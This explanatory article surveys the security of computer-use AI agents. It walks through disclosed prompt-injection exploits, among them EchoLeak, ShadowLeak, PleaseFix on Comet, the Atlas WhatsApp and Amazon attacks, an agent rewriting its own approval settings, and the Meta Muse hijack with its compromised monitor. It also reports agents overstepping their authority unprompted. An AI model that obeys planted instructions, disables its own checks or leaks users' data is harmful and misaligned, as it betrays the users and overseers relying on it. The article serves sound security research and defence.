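# The security of computer-use AI agents and the pace of disclosed exploits

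## What is a computer-use agent, and why is it hard to secure?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software made for people. The user states a goal in ordinary language, such as filling in a registration form or moving figures from a web page into a spreadsheet, and the agent pursues it by reading the screen or page and then clicking, typing or running commands. The agent is built on a large language model, the same kind of system that runs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A chatbot gives its user text to act on, while a tool-using agent runs the model in a loop, choosing actions and reading their results. A computer-use agent is a tool-using agent that works with the same tools as people, such as the mouse, keyboard, browser and command line.

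Language models tend to follow instructions that appear anywhere in their input, and strangers write much of what an agent reads, including web pages and incoming email. With a chatbot, the damage from hostile text is usually limited to a misleading answer. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that the same text can lead an agent to run code, leak data or take irreversible actions.

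### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the loop. An application sends the model the user's request and a list of available actions, currently 17, including taking a screenshot, clicking at a point, typing and scrolling. The model returns one or more action requests, such as a click 512 pixels across and 742 down, followed by a screenshot. The application performs these in order on a real or virtual machine and sends back a result for each, an image for the screenshot and a short line of text for the click. The model then either requests more actions or ends the loop by replying in words. The user need not take part between the initial request and that reply.

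The model never operates the computer directly. Ordinary software called the harness gives the model its context, runs its tools and enforces permissions. An attacker can get the model to request a harmful action, or get the harness to perform one it should have refused. Small design choices in the harness matter. For example, the model can request several actions in one turn, enough to complete a multistep operation, so Anthropic tells developers who want a person to approve consequential actions to check before each action runs rather than once per turn.

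*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi et al., 2025) divides the loop more finely, into perception, context integration, reasoning, action and feedback. Context integration combines the new screenshot with the user's instructions, the agent's memory and the task history in a single input. Since the application normally resends the whole conversation every round, a malicious sentence the agent read in round two is still in the input in round ten. The agent also plans from a still image, and the page may change before the click lands, which an attacker can exploit. To address this, OpenAI's sample code for developers rechecks the target immediately before the click.

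### What different agents can touch

A browser agent works inside a web browser, often using the user's logged-in accounts, so it can access whatever those accounts can, including mail, calendars, customer records and sometimes a bank. Jones and colleagues assume that a typical session uses stored log-ins and doesn't require the user to authenticate again between tasks. They add that the website cannot reliably distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's.

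A desktop agent controls a whole machine and can open any file or program on it, including the browser. How much this exposes depends on whose machine it is. Anthropic runs its reference version in a container, an isolated environment with a virtual display and its own copies of Firefox and LibreOffice, so an attacker who hijacked the agent would find little worth stealing. That changes once the user gives the agent a password, and Anthropic warns that log-ins raise the risk of a bad outcome.

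A coding agent reads and edits code and runs commands on a developer's machine or a server. It seldom needs to see a screen. It can reach source code and the access keys in configuration files, and it can often publish software, so an attacker who hijacks one agent can harm many people who never used it.

These types overlap in practice. Anthropic's introductory example gives the model a command line and a text editor as well as a mouse. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model operate an interface by writing short scripts, which can combine many actions in one call, though it still supports single clicks. Confining an agent to a browser also doesn't reliably limit what it can do. When Jones and colleagues tested OpenAI's Operator and similar agents, hostile content could lead an agent through a series of harmless-looking steps that ended in running untrusted code.

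### From public beta to the user's own browser

Computer-use agents have a short commercial history. On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released computer use as a public beta, announced in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). Anthropic knew about the weakness from the start and warned users in a companion post that a model reading screenshots from an internet-connected computer might encounter hostile instructions in them. It also advised precautions.

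OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, a research preview for its Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) says the agent worked in its own browser. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind it, which used the buttons, menus and text fields that people see and didn't need a special programming interface for each site. In July 2025 OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT as "agent mode", and in October it launched Atlas, a browser built around ChatGPT. Google added its Gemini assistant to Chrome, and other companies released AI browsers and extensions.

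OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, spread quickly in early 2026 among people who ran it for themselves. Qi and colleagues already treat it as a case study in real-world security failures. Its security advisories are public, so its record of flaws is unusually open.

OpenAI shut down its Atlas browser after ten months, according to Hale's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (2026), and it stopped working on 9 August 2026. Its abilities moved to other products. In October 2026, OpenAI upgraded its Chrome extension, which has about 7 million users, so that ChatGPT can read across a person's open tabs, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. In its Work mode, meant for longer tasks, ChatGPT can also send messages, fill in forms and download files, including on sites such as Gmail or Salesforce where the user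 has already signed in. By default it asks before working with each new site, according to SMARTmania's *ChatGPT nyní umí nahlížet do záložek v prohlížeči* (2026), a Czech report that also describes Google's rival "auto browse" feature in Chrome. Anthropic offers developers both a desktop and a browser toolset and sells a coding agent, Claude Code.

OpenAI also runs a cloud browser on its own servers for ChatGPT Work. *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* (Voorhees, 2026) describes it as a way to let the agent use sites that require a login without revealing the credentials to the model. This keeps the password from anyone who hijacks the agent, but it does less to limit what a hijacked agent can do once it is logged in. In the two years since the first beta, vendors have steadily given agents access to more logged-in sessions.

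### Instructions and data in one stream

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an AI system is likely to read, such as a web page or an email, and so steers the system without having access to it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the attack in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, most people who worried about hostile prompts had pictured a user typing them. The researchers demonstrated the attack against Bing's chat assistant, then running on GPT-4, and found that text on a page could affect the model even when it was invisible to the human reader.

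In the three years since then, vendors have released many models and trained them to resist injections, but they have not claimed to have solved the problem. Anthropic still tells developers that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in content, even when they conflict with the user's instructions. It has added classifiers, separate programs that scan each screenshot for likely injections, but says developers should still take the other precautions.

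In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who publishes without his surname, explains why prompt injection is so hard to fix by comparing it with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending their own command and the user's text separately. This works because the database engine treats the two differently and never interprets the text as a command, whatever it contains.

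A language model has no such division to enforce. The harness joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the web page into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which the model reads and writes. The model computes the probability of the next token from all the earlier ones, with no separate record of who wrote each. Developers can put labels around the untrusted part and train the model to give labelled text less weight. But the labels are themselves tokens, and training only creates a tendency, which well-chosen text may overcome. David C concludes that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection as they can rule out the database attack, and should plan for the risk that remains.

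*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that even a clean separation would not be enough. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The email contains a claim that may be true, with no hidden command. An agent that believes such claims will pay refunds on forged approvals, but one that disregards everything in its email will ignore genuine ones. More generally, an attacker can assert any fact that would make an action appropriate, so no fixed policy blocks every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests.

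The argument is informal, as its proponents say, and it assumes that the agent cannot check the claim when it has to decide. It would not apply to an agent that could look up the approval in the finance system. It also provides no estimate of how many attacks must succeed, or how many honest requests a strict policy would reject. Still, it rules out having agents simply ignore whatever strangers tell them, because people use agents to deal with what strangers send.

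### A deputy with the user's keys

Computer security has long called this the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks authority tricks a program into using its authority on their behalf. In the classical cases, programmers could fix the program, for example by making it check on whose behalf each request was made. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they identify who is asking from the same stream of tokens that the attacker writes into. He advises designers to assume that a successful prompt injection will do the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

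The worst damage an agent can do depends on its combination of tools. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identifies three capabilities that together allow theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, gives the example of an email assistant. The inbox is private, anyone can put text into it, and the assistant can send mail. A stranger could therefore take over the user's accounts by sending a message that asks the assistant to forward any password-reset emails to him and delete the originals. The user, who only asked for a summary of the morning's email, would see no sign of this in the inbox.

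This theft fails if any one of the three is missing, so the trifecta is a useful test for a proposed set of tools. The test is harder to apply than it looks, because outward channels are easy to overlook. Loading an image from an attacker's server, for example, can send data out in the request. People also combine all three without noticing, especially through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Willison cites a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, that supplied all three by itself because it could read public comments from strangers, open private code and publish proposed changes. The trifecta also tests only for theft, and an agent that cannot send anything out may still delete files or make a payment.

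Agent products have become harder for users to understand. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison calls ChatGPT Work "extraordinarily confusing and very powerful". He also notes that on several paid plans, Anthropic has made Claude Code default to "auto mode", in which the agent asks the user for approval less often.

### The vocabulary of flaws

Security researchers describe such problems in terms that predate AI. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone could use to do harm. An exploit is a working method of doing so. A proof of concept is an exploit that a researcher builds to demonstrate the vulnerability. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue that gives each recorded software vulnerability its own identifier. A CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, based on factors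 such as how easily an attacker can use it and how much damage follows.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates these terms. Qi and colleagues cite it as CVE-2025-32711, a "zero-click" case, meaning that the victim need do nothing beyond normal use. A crafted email could expose sensitive data, and Microsoft patched the flaw. But the terms fit agents imperfectly. A patch is supposed to remove a weakness, whereas Willison observes that in the cases he has collected, vendors have usually closed the route by which data left and could not remove the model's tendency to follow the planted instruction.

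### Hijacking, misuse and overreach

Exploits and CVEs concern outsiders who hijack someone else's agent. An agent can also do harm on its owner's instructions, as when a fraudster has it send scam messages. The owner is entitled to instruct the agent, so the question is what the vendor should allow. Jailbreaking, in which a user prompts a model to bypass its maker's restrictions, belongs to this second category. Willison complains that developers who confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection wrongly conclude that injection is not their problem.

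An agent can also exceed its authority with no attacker present. This is a problem of judgement and reliability, though the boundary with hijacking is not sharp. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an email assistant, running on the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B, a user's request that authorised it only to read. The assistant sent a reply in 54.0 per cent of cases when an incoming message falsely claimed that it had permission to do so, and in 49.8 per cent when the message contained an ordinary request without that claim. The false claim therefore raised the rate by only about four percentage points.

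## How does hostile content take over an agent?

Most attacks on agents follow the same sequence, whatever the product. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has reported prompt-injection flaws in agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others, calls it the AI Kill Chain. "Kill chain" was originally a military term. In computer security it means the steps an attack must complete in order, so a defender can stop the attack by breaking any one of them.

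### The AI Kill Chain

In *Agentic ProbLLMs*, a talk to the Chaos Communication Congress, Rehberger (2025) describes three stages. In the first, prompt injection, hostile content enters the model's context. In the second, confused deputy, the model treats that content as an instruction and starts to carry it out with the user's authority. In the third, automatic tool invocation, the harness runs the tool the model has called, without effective approval from a person. This usually leaks private data or runs the attacker's code. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), the conference paper based on the talk, draws the pattern from more than two dozen flaws in coding agents that Rehberger's Month of AI Bugs project documented in August 2025.

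The first two stages are separate because hostile text does no harm if the agent reads it and carries on with its task. The harness's designers have the most direct control over the third stage. Willison (2025) stresses the word "automatic" in *The Summer of Johann*. The word matters because many agents ask a person to confirm each action, and a person who really checks will stop the attack.

However, approval can fail in several ways. Designers may exempt commands that look harmless. Anthropic did this in Claude Code until June 2025, when it fixed a flaw (CVE-2025-55284) that let some exempt commands leak data. An agent may also be able to change its own approval settings, or the user may click "allow". In September 2026 an outside researcher found a flaw in Muse, Meta's personal agent, that could expose the user's files and emails, but only if the user selected "allow" on a security notice.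 Meta responded with a more prominent warning, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*.

Other researchers divide attacks into different stages. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) argues that prompt injections have grown over three years from isolated manipulations into multistep, malware-like attacks, which it calls promptware. Pillar Security's *The AI Kill Chain* describes its own four-step model under the same name as Rehberger's. Rehberger's model is the easiest to apply to the cases below because a vendor might have stopped the attack at any of its stages.

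### Claude's computer use, October 2024

Rehberger tested Anthropic's computer-use beta in the month of its release. He put up a web page that invited the agent to download and run a program disguised as a support tool. The agent saw the page in a screenshot, clicked the link, downloaded the program and launched it. The program then connected the machine to Rehberger's server, from which he could send it commands. He calls such a machine a "ZombAI".

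The attack used only the agent's ordinary ability to click, download and run programs, and nobody had to approve any of it. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" rather than treating it as a flaw to fix, saying its disclaimer already warned of the risk. In Rehberger's view, that left developers to handle the risk themselves. He advised them to limit the agent's outbound network connections so that a hijacked agent can't contact its attacker.

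Anthropic has since released many models and added classifiers that scan screenshots, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how easily Claude can be taken over today. But the same attack still worked in August 2025, when Rehberger used it against OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, as Willison records. An attacker may therefore be able to develop an injection against one product and try it unchanged on others.

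### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails, files and chats. It barely counts as a computer-use agent, because the version that researchers attacked could not operate a desktop or even send an email by itself, but it could still leak data.

*Trust No AI* (2024), a paper by Rehberger, describes an earlier flaw in Copilot that he found in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the inbox for sensitive information and hide it in a link, but the data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data without a click, which they named EchoLeak.

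*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the attack. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email to an employee, who need not open it. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches for relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before answering. The search brings in the attacker's email along with the company's own files. The email's instructions make the model pick out sensitive details from that input and write them into the address of an image in its answer. When the software displays the answer, it automatically requests the image, and the request carries the details to the attacker while the employee sees at most a broken picture.

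Microsoft had three safeguards in place. A classifier looked for injected instructions in incoming content, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy blocked images from unapproved addresses. Each had a gap. The image request, for example, passed through a Microsoft service that the policy trusted. The attacker abused Copilot's right to read whatever the employee could read. Loading the image should have required approval, but no one would think to ask for it because software loads images all the time.

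Aim Security reported the flaw privately. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June, and Microsoft said it knew of no attack on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database, which scores CVEs independently, gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

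Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world zero-click prompt injection in a production system. "Real-world" here means the product was in wide use, but the theft took place only in a researcher's tests.

ShadowLeak, reported to OpenAI the same June, worked similarly against ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web to compile reports. An email with visually hidden instructions made the agent search the user's Gmail for sensitive data and then visit a web address that carried the data out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the visit came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no trace of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025.

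### GitHub Copilot and CVE-2025-53773

GitHub Copilot, a different product from Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a coding agent that works inside the editor Visual Studio Code. Hostile text can reach such an agent through a web page, a bug report or a GitHub issue (a public note that anyone can attach to a software project). In 2025, Copilot needed the developer's approval to run a command, but it could create and change files without approval.

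Rehberger found that Copilot could change the file that held its own settings, including whether it had to ask for approval. An injected instruction could therefore make the agent turn off approval and then run any command the attacker chose on the developer's Windows or macOS machine. Two other researchers, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk, reported the same flaw, and Microsoft fixed it on 12 August 2025 in its monthly security update.

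The design error was to treat permission to write files as less powerful than permission to run commands. Rehberger found the same weakness in Amp and Amazon's Kiro. He notes that two agents working on the same project may be able to change each other's settings even if neither can change its own.

Rehberger also built a proof of concept, AgentHopper, to show how far an attack using such a flaw could spread. When a developer asks a coding agent to work on a software project that contains AgentHopper, the agent runs the hidden program. It then copies itself into the developer's other projects and uploads them to GitHub, where colleagues can download them and spread it further through their own agents. Rehberger wrote it with the help of Google's coding agent and added a switch so that each step of its spread needed his approval. Like the computer viruses that spread on floppy disks in the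 1980s, AgentHopper needs people to pass on the infected material, unless a company runs coding agents automatically on every change to its software.

### PleaseFix: from a calendar invitation to local files

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, gave the name PleaseFix to a family of flaws in browser agents from several vendors. The name plays on ClickFix, a common trick in which criminals persuade people to copy and run a malicious command, because in PleaseFix the attacker persuades the agent instead. Zenity published the first case in March 2026, an attack on Comet, the search company Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* gives an unusually full account of the attack, including Perplexity's first, incomplete repair.

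The researchers first looked at what Comet could access. Any browser can display files on its owner's computer if the owner types the right kind of address. This is safe enough in an ordinary browser, since only the owner types addresses. Comet's agent could open these addresses too, and it looked through local folders when the researchers directly asked it to. This didn't breach a security boundary, because the user had asked for it. But the agent now decided whether to open files based on its interpretation of what the user wanted, so an attacker who could change that interpretation would gain access to the files.

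The attack starts with a calendar invitation. Zenity's example was for a job interview, with plausible names, an agenda and a time at the top of the description. The hostile text was far below, after a long blank space that few people would scroll past, but the agent reads the whole description. The attack takes effect only when the user asks Comet to accept the meeting, which is the kind of chore people give a browser agent.

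Comet then reads the invitation, in which the hidden text presents a visit to an outside website as part of accepting. The agent goes to the site, where the attacker can give it instructions of any length. These direct it to the computer's file system, again under the pretext of accepting the meeting. The agent searches the folders, then finds and reads a file of dummy passwords that the researchers had placed there. Finally, it sends the file's contents to the attacker's server by loading a web address that contains them. The browser handles this request as an ordinary page load.

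Zenity Labs calls the technique "intent collision". The injected text presents the attacker's steps as the way to fulfil the user's request, so the agent merges the two into a single plan and never has to choose between them. A safeguard that looks for a change of goal therefore has little to detect. In one version of the demonstration, Comet issued a warning only after it had sent the file. In another, where the agent worked in the background, the user saw no warning.

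Zenity says the attack "requires no exploit", and TechRadar repeated the phrase in its headline, *The attack requires no exploit, no user clicks*. Zenity means that the attack used no conventional software bug, but it was plainly an exploit in the usual sense of the word. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* overstates the case when it says that the attack needed no user interaction, since the user had to ask Comet to deal with the invitation. "Zero-click" still fits, because such a request is normal use.

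Zenity gives no success rate for the attack. Its researchers set up two Google accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim, and revised the invitation until it worked reliably across a range of ordinary requests. A real attacker could rehearse in the same way and then need only one attempt on the target. This rehearsal is noisy, though, and Zenity regards it as a good opportunity for a vendor to catch someone preparing an attack.

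The repair took 114 days. Zenity reported the flaw on 22 October 2025, and a month later Bugcrowd, which handled the report, changed its severity to P1. Perplexity acknowledged the flaw on 4 December and issued a fix on 23 January 2026. Within four days, Zenity found that a differently written address still opened the same files. Perplexity began work on this the same day, and Zenity extended its publication deadline from 90 days to 120. On 13 February, Zenity confirmed that a second patch worked.

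Perplexity's final fix is a rule in the browser's code that stops the agent from opening local files, whatever the model decides. Users can still open them by hand. Perplexity also made the agent stricter about asking for confirmation, which Zenity considers useful but weaker because it still depends on the model. The rule blocks only the last stage of the attack. Hostile text in an invitation could presumably still mislead the agent, which could then act on any website where the user had signed in. Zenity's second attack on Comet worked this way, using the user's password manager to steal stored passwords or take over the whole account without breaking the password manager itself.

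### Atlas, WhatsApp and Amazon

Zenity presented the larger study at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 5 August 2026. It covered browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity and reported more than 20 flaws, according to The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* (2026). The most instructive results came from OpenAI's Atlas, which Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* calls the most hardened browser agent the company had tested. Atlas could not open local files, so the Comet attack would have failed on it. It also blocked certain pages, used classifiers to check web addresses and asked for confirmation before sensitive actions.

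In the first demonstration, the user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. The researchers had planted a comment under the post that sent Atlas to their own page, which contained hidden instructions. Atlas then opened WhatsApp's website, where the user was already signed in, and messaged every contact to recommend the newsletter. The attack exploited no flaw in WhatsApp, and encryption could not prevent it because the messages came from the user's account.

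The researchers disguised the instructions to get past OpenAI's filters and combined them with the user's request, as they had with Comet. They also made false claims about the setting so that sending the messages would seem harmless. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn of this kind of attack.

News reports called the attack worm-like because each message invited its recipient to visit the same page. Unlike a worm, which spreads by itself, this message could spread further only if the recipient gave the newsletter to a vulnerable agent. A recipient who opened the page in person would not have sent any messages. But people tend to trust a friend's recommendation, and such a message could travel further as more people use browser agents.

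The second demonstration began with a similar comment and took Atlas to Amazon. The agent added the attacker's delivery address to the user's account and put a tablet in the basket. OpenAI's safeguards then stopped it from completing the purchase, so the researchers had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. Rufus had not been hijacked, but it placed the order because the request appeared to come from the customer, as NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts* explains.

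OpenAI's block covered the purchase button, but Amazon had since added a way to buy through its assistant, Rufus. A vendor can require confirmation before its agent presses any purchase button it knows of, but websites are adding assistants that take requests in plain language, and to a browser agent those look like any other text box. Neither product clearly broke its own rules, since Atlas did not press the button and Rufus carried out a request from a customer who was properly signed in.

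Zenity also attacked Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The user asked for a summary of recent emails, and invisible instructions in one of them led the agent to run the attacker's code inside the user's signed-in session, despite a safeguard that should have prevented it. The code copied the inbox, and another version shared every file in the user's Google Drive with the attacker. The researchers also took over Slack and X accounts by requesting a sign-in code or a password reset and having the agent read the emailed code. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, which describes these attacks, adds that Anthropic classified the reports as "informative", the label it had given Rehberger's in 2024. According to CTech, the researchers used Comet, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Edge to reach developer tools and internal services on the user's side, potentially enough to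 control the machine.

Some vendors issued fixes, and others said that their agents were working as intended. OpenAI, which had received Zenity's report in January, told *Wired* magazine that it had since deployed an update "to address the issue" and had carried the protections over to the browsing features of its new ChatGPT app. SecurityWeek nevertheless reported in August that the findings remained unpatched, reasoning that the attack relies on the product's intended functions of reading web pages and acting on the user's accounts. Both may be true if the update made the attack harder but not impossible, though neither account cites an independent test. Atlas stopped working four days after the presentation, so the main question now is whether the attack would succeed against the products that replaced it.

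Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, told reporters that this was "not a bug we can patch away". He has a commercial interest in that view, but the details support much of it. Browsers have long used a rule called the same-origin policy to keep one website from interfering with another. An agent that reads an attacker's comment on X and then acts on it in WhatsApp gets around that rule, because the agent itself carries the instructions from one site to the other.

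### Meta Muse: a hijack by way of the browser

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 as a personal agent that works through its users' connected online accounts and can make purchases for them. Its designers assumed that attackers would sometimes hijack it and tried to limit the damage. Each user's agent runs on its own cloud computer. A monitor called Sentinel is meant to check everything the agent sends out, and the system stores passwords and access tokens where the agent cannot reach them.

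On 20 November the security firm NebuSec published an attack that got past all of this, starting from one malicious web page. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that the page could alter the user's conversations and stored memories and copy them to an outside server, with no approval prompt. The researchers then took full control of the user's cloud computer, including the stored credentials and Sentinel itself. They did not reach the shared server underneath or any other user's machine.

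Unlike the earlier cases, this attack began when Muse used its built-in browser to turn the malicious page into a document, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*. The page exploited a bug in that browser to run code directly. A weakness in Sentinel let the conversations out, and flaws in Linux, for which NebuSec generated exploits automatically, gave the researchers the rest of their access. The Hacker News gives a slightly different order, with the browser bug coming in only after the theft of the conversations.

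If TechRadar's version is right, the attacker only had to get the model to open and export a page. The second stage of Rehberger's chain, where the model mistakes content for instructions, hardly matters in such an attack, and even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented it. An agent that opens pages written by strangers is exposed to any vulnerability in the software it uses to open them.

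NebuSec says Muse's developers fixed all the flaws before publication. TechRadar states this as fact, but Meta had not publicly confirmed the fixes when The Hacker News reported on them. TechRadar also reports no sign of real attacks, but The Hacker News notes that NebuSec doesn't say in its account whether anyone had accessed user data before the fixes.

Muse has also had more familiar flaws. On 2 November Meta disclosed that a researcher had built a web page whose text imitated the messages that Muse's own browsing tool sends to the model. The agent treated the text as if it came from the tool and performed actions that its safeguards should have blocked. Meta says that its classifiers now detect the original attack and 100 variations of it. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* notes that Meta did not provide independent verification of that result or say how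 often the classifiers raise false alarms.

### What images and screenshots add

An agent that works from screenshots can read text in images, so an image can carry an injection. The 2024 attack on Claude worked this way, and Pillar Security lists images, text and voice as possible forms of hostile input.

This gives attackers more places to put instructions. Advertisements, product photographs and profile pictures can all contain writing, and many websites let strangers upload images. A filter that searches a page's text will miss words that exist only as pixels. To catch them, a vendor has to examine the picture itself, which is why Anthropic runs its classifiers on screenshots. A desktop agent's screenshot may also include content from outside the page it is working on, such as another window or an incoming message preview.

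Relying on screenshots does rule out some ways of hiding instructions. An agent that sees only the visible part of a page would have missed the text far down in Zenity's calendar invitation unless it scrolled. It would also miss characters that the screen doesn't display. Google's Gemini models do read such characters, and Rehberger showed that an innocent-looking GitHub issue could use them to carry hidden commands to Jules, Google's coding agent. He first reported the behaviour to Google in February 2024, and by his account the company had not changed it in the models as of December 2025.

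Many agents read both a page's underlying text and its image, which exposes them to attacks through either one. A person watching the agent sees only the screen, and may not notice small or faint writing even there. Published demonstrations against commercial agents have mostly used text, so there is less evidence about how well image-based attacks work in practice.

### Instructions that outlast the session

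Closing a hijacked session normally ends the attack, because the next session starts with a fresh context. Memory can let an attack persist across sessions. Several assistants save notes about the user, such as a preference or an ongoing project, and add them to the model's input in later conversations. If hostile content can get the agent to save an instruction as a note, that instruction is added to later conversations too, even after the original page is gone.

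Rehberger demonstrated that an injection could store an instruction in ChatGPT's memory, making it fetch new orders from a page the attacker could edit. The attacker could then change what ChatGPT did from day to day without contacting the victim again. Rehberger got data out through a gap in OpenAI's list of trusted image hosts. OpenAI closed that gap, but the fix did not stop attackers from planting memories.

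Tenable's *HackedGPT* reports seven similar flaws and techniques in ChatGPT, then running on GPT-5, including a way to make an attack persist. BeyondMachines' *Multiple vulnerabilities reported in ChatGPT that enable zero click data theft* explains that a planted memory can keep leaking information in later conversations until someone deletes it by hand. Users who never check their stored memories have no particular reason to suspect one. The Muse attack used a different method, but it also let the researchers rewrite what the agent remembered about its user.

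Safeguards that work at first can also fail later because of how an agent stores information. Researchers at the University of Washington found that some browser agents mix information from different sources in memory, probably because they revise and compress their notes to save space. Suppose an agent reads a Reddit page containing an instruction to post the user's bank number the next time it visits the site. The agent may well refuse, because it can tell that the instruction came from a web page. But if it stores a shortened version without the source, it may later mistake the instruction for something the user wanted.

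The researchers sent their findings to the companies. Perplexity and OpenAI declined the report, Anthropic and Firefox did not respond, and the exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave went better. The researchers know of no clear way to solve the problem without limiting what the browsers can do. Firefox's AI Mode carried the least risk of those they tested, but it was also the least capable.

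## Which flaws lie in the software around the model?

An attacker can manipulate the model itself or exploit a flaw, such as a missing check, in the software around it (the harness). Many of the exploits researchers disclosed in 2026 depend wholly or partly on such flaws. Most of these flaws are mistakes that programmers have made for decades, but in an agent they can expose everything the user has allowed it to access.

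Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the companies' own public software projects. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes an attack in which a stranger submits a tidy bug report containing commands. An automated agent reads the report, gets the commands approved and posts their output publicly. Anthropic's system leaked secrets this way. Meged says that prompt injection only delivered the attack, and that the vulnerabilities lay in the harness's rules for what to trust. The leak came from combining two individually reasonable rules, one that approved a command because it looked safe and one that published the output by default.

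One way to tell the two kinds of weakness apart is to ask whether a model that never obeyed strangers would have stopped the attack. Such a model would have stopped Meged's attack, as would a harness that kept the output private. It would not stop attacks that use some of the flaws below, because the attacker's request either reaches the tools without passing through the model or looks exactly like the user's.

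### The same-origin policy

Browsers have enforced the same-origin policy since 1995, according to the University of Washington. An origin is roughly a website, and the policy stops one origin from reading or changing another's content, so a person can safely visit a malicious site in one tab while a bank's site is open in another. The policy also applies within a single page to frames, which display material from other sites. For example, an advertisement in a frame can't read the email around it.

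An agent weakens this protection if it can read both websites. When a user asks for a summary of a page, the agent may read the page and all its frames, then type what it read into a form that belongs to one of them. Neither website has read the other's data directly, so the browser does not block the transfer.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested how seven products handle this. They built a set of test websites and, in late January and early February 2026, manually gave each agent the same kinds of request to see what it read, what it did on a page and what it remembered afterwards. The table gives the results most relevant to theft between sites.

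| Agent | Read frames from other sites | Typed into a page when the user asked | Followed a page's instructions in a simple test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas (agent mode) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, in "auto browse" | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
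| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The first four agents could both read another site's content and act on a page, so a successful prompt injection could make them carry data from one site to another. On Atlas, the researchers demonstrated a malicious page stealing the contents of a frame inside it, and a malicious frame stealing from the page around it. The second attack is more worrying because sites with sensitive data usually prevent other sites from displaying them in a frame, but a page with private information may well carry advertisements in frames.

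For Gemini, Claude and Comet, the researchers showed only that the conditions for an attack existed. These agents refused to follow the test page's instructions, and the researchers didn't try a more persuasive injection. They argue that the separation between websites is now only as strong as the model's resistance to injected instructions. Previously, the browser enforced that separation in code, regardless of a page's text.

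OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection. The objection has some force because, in the simple test, the user told the agent to do whatever the page instructed, which made the attack much easier than it would be for a real attacker. But the paper describes the theft on Atlas as a full proof of concept, and Zenity's later WhatsApp attack on Atlas needed no such help from the user, so the missing step was achievable.

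The study records what each agent did, which may not be all it could do. An agent may ignore a frame because the browser never supplies its contents or because the model has learned to decline, and only the first reliably prevents access. In Firefox, the researchers could see the exact text the browser sent to the model, which omitted the frames entirely. For most of the others, they had to infer the reason from the agent's behaviour.

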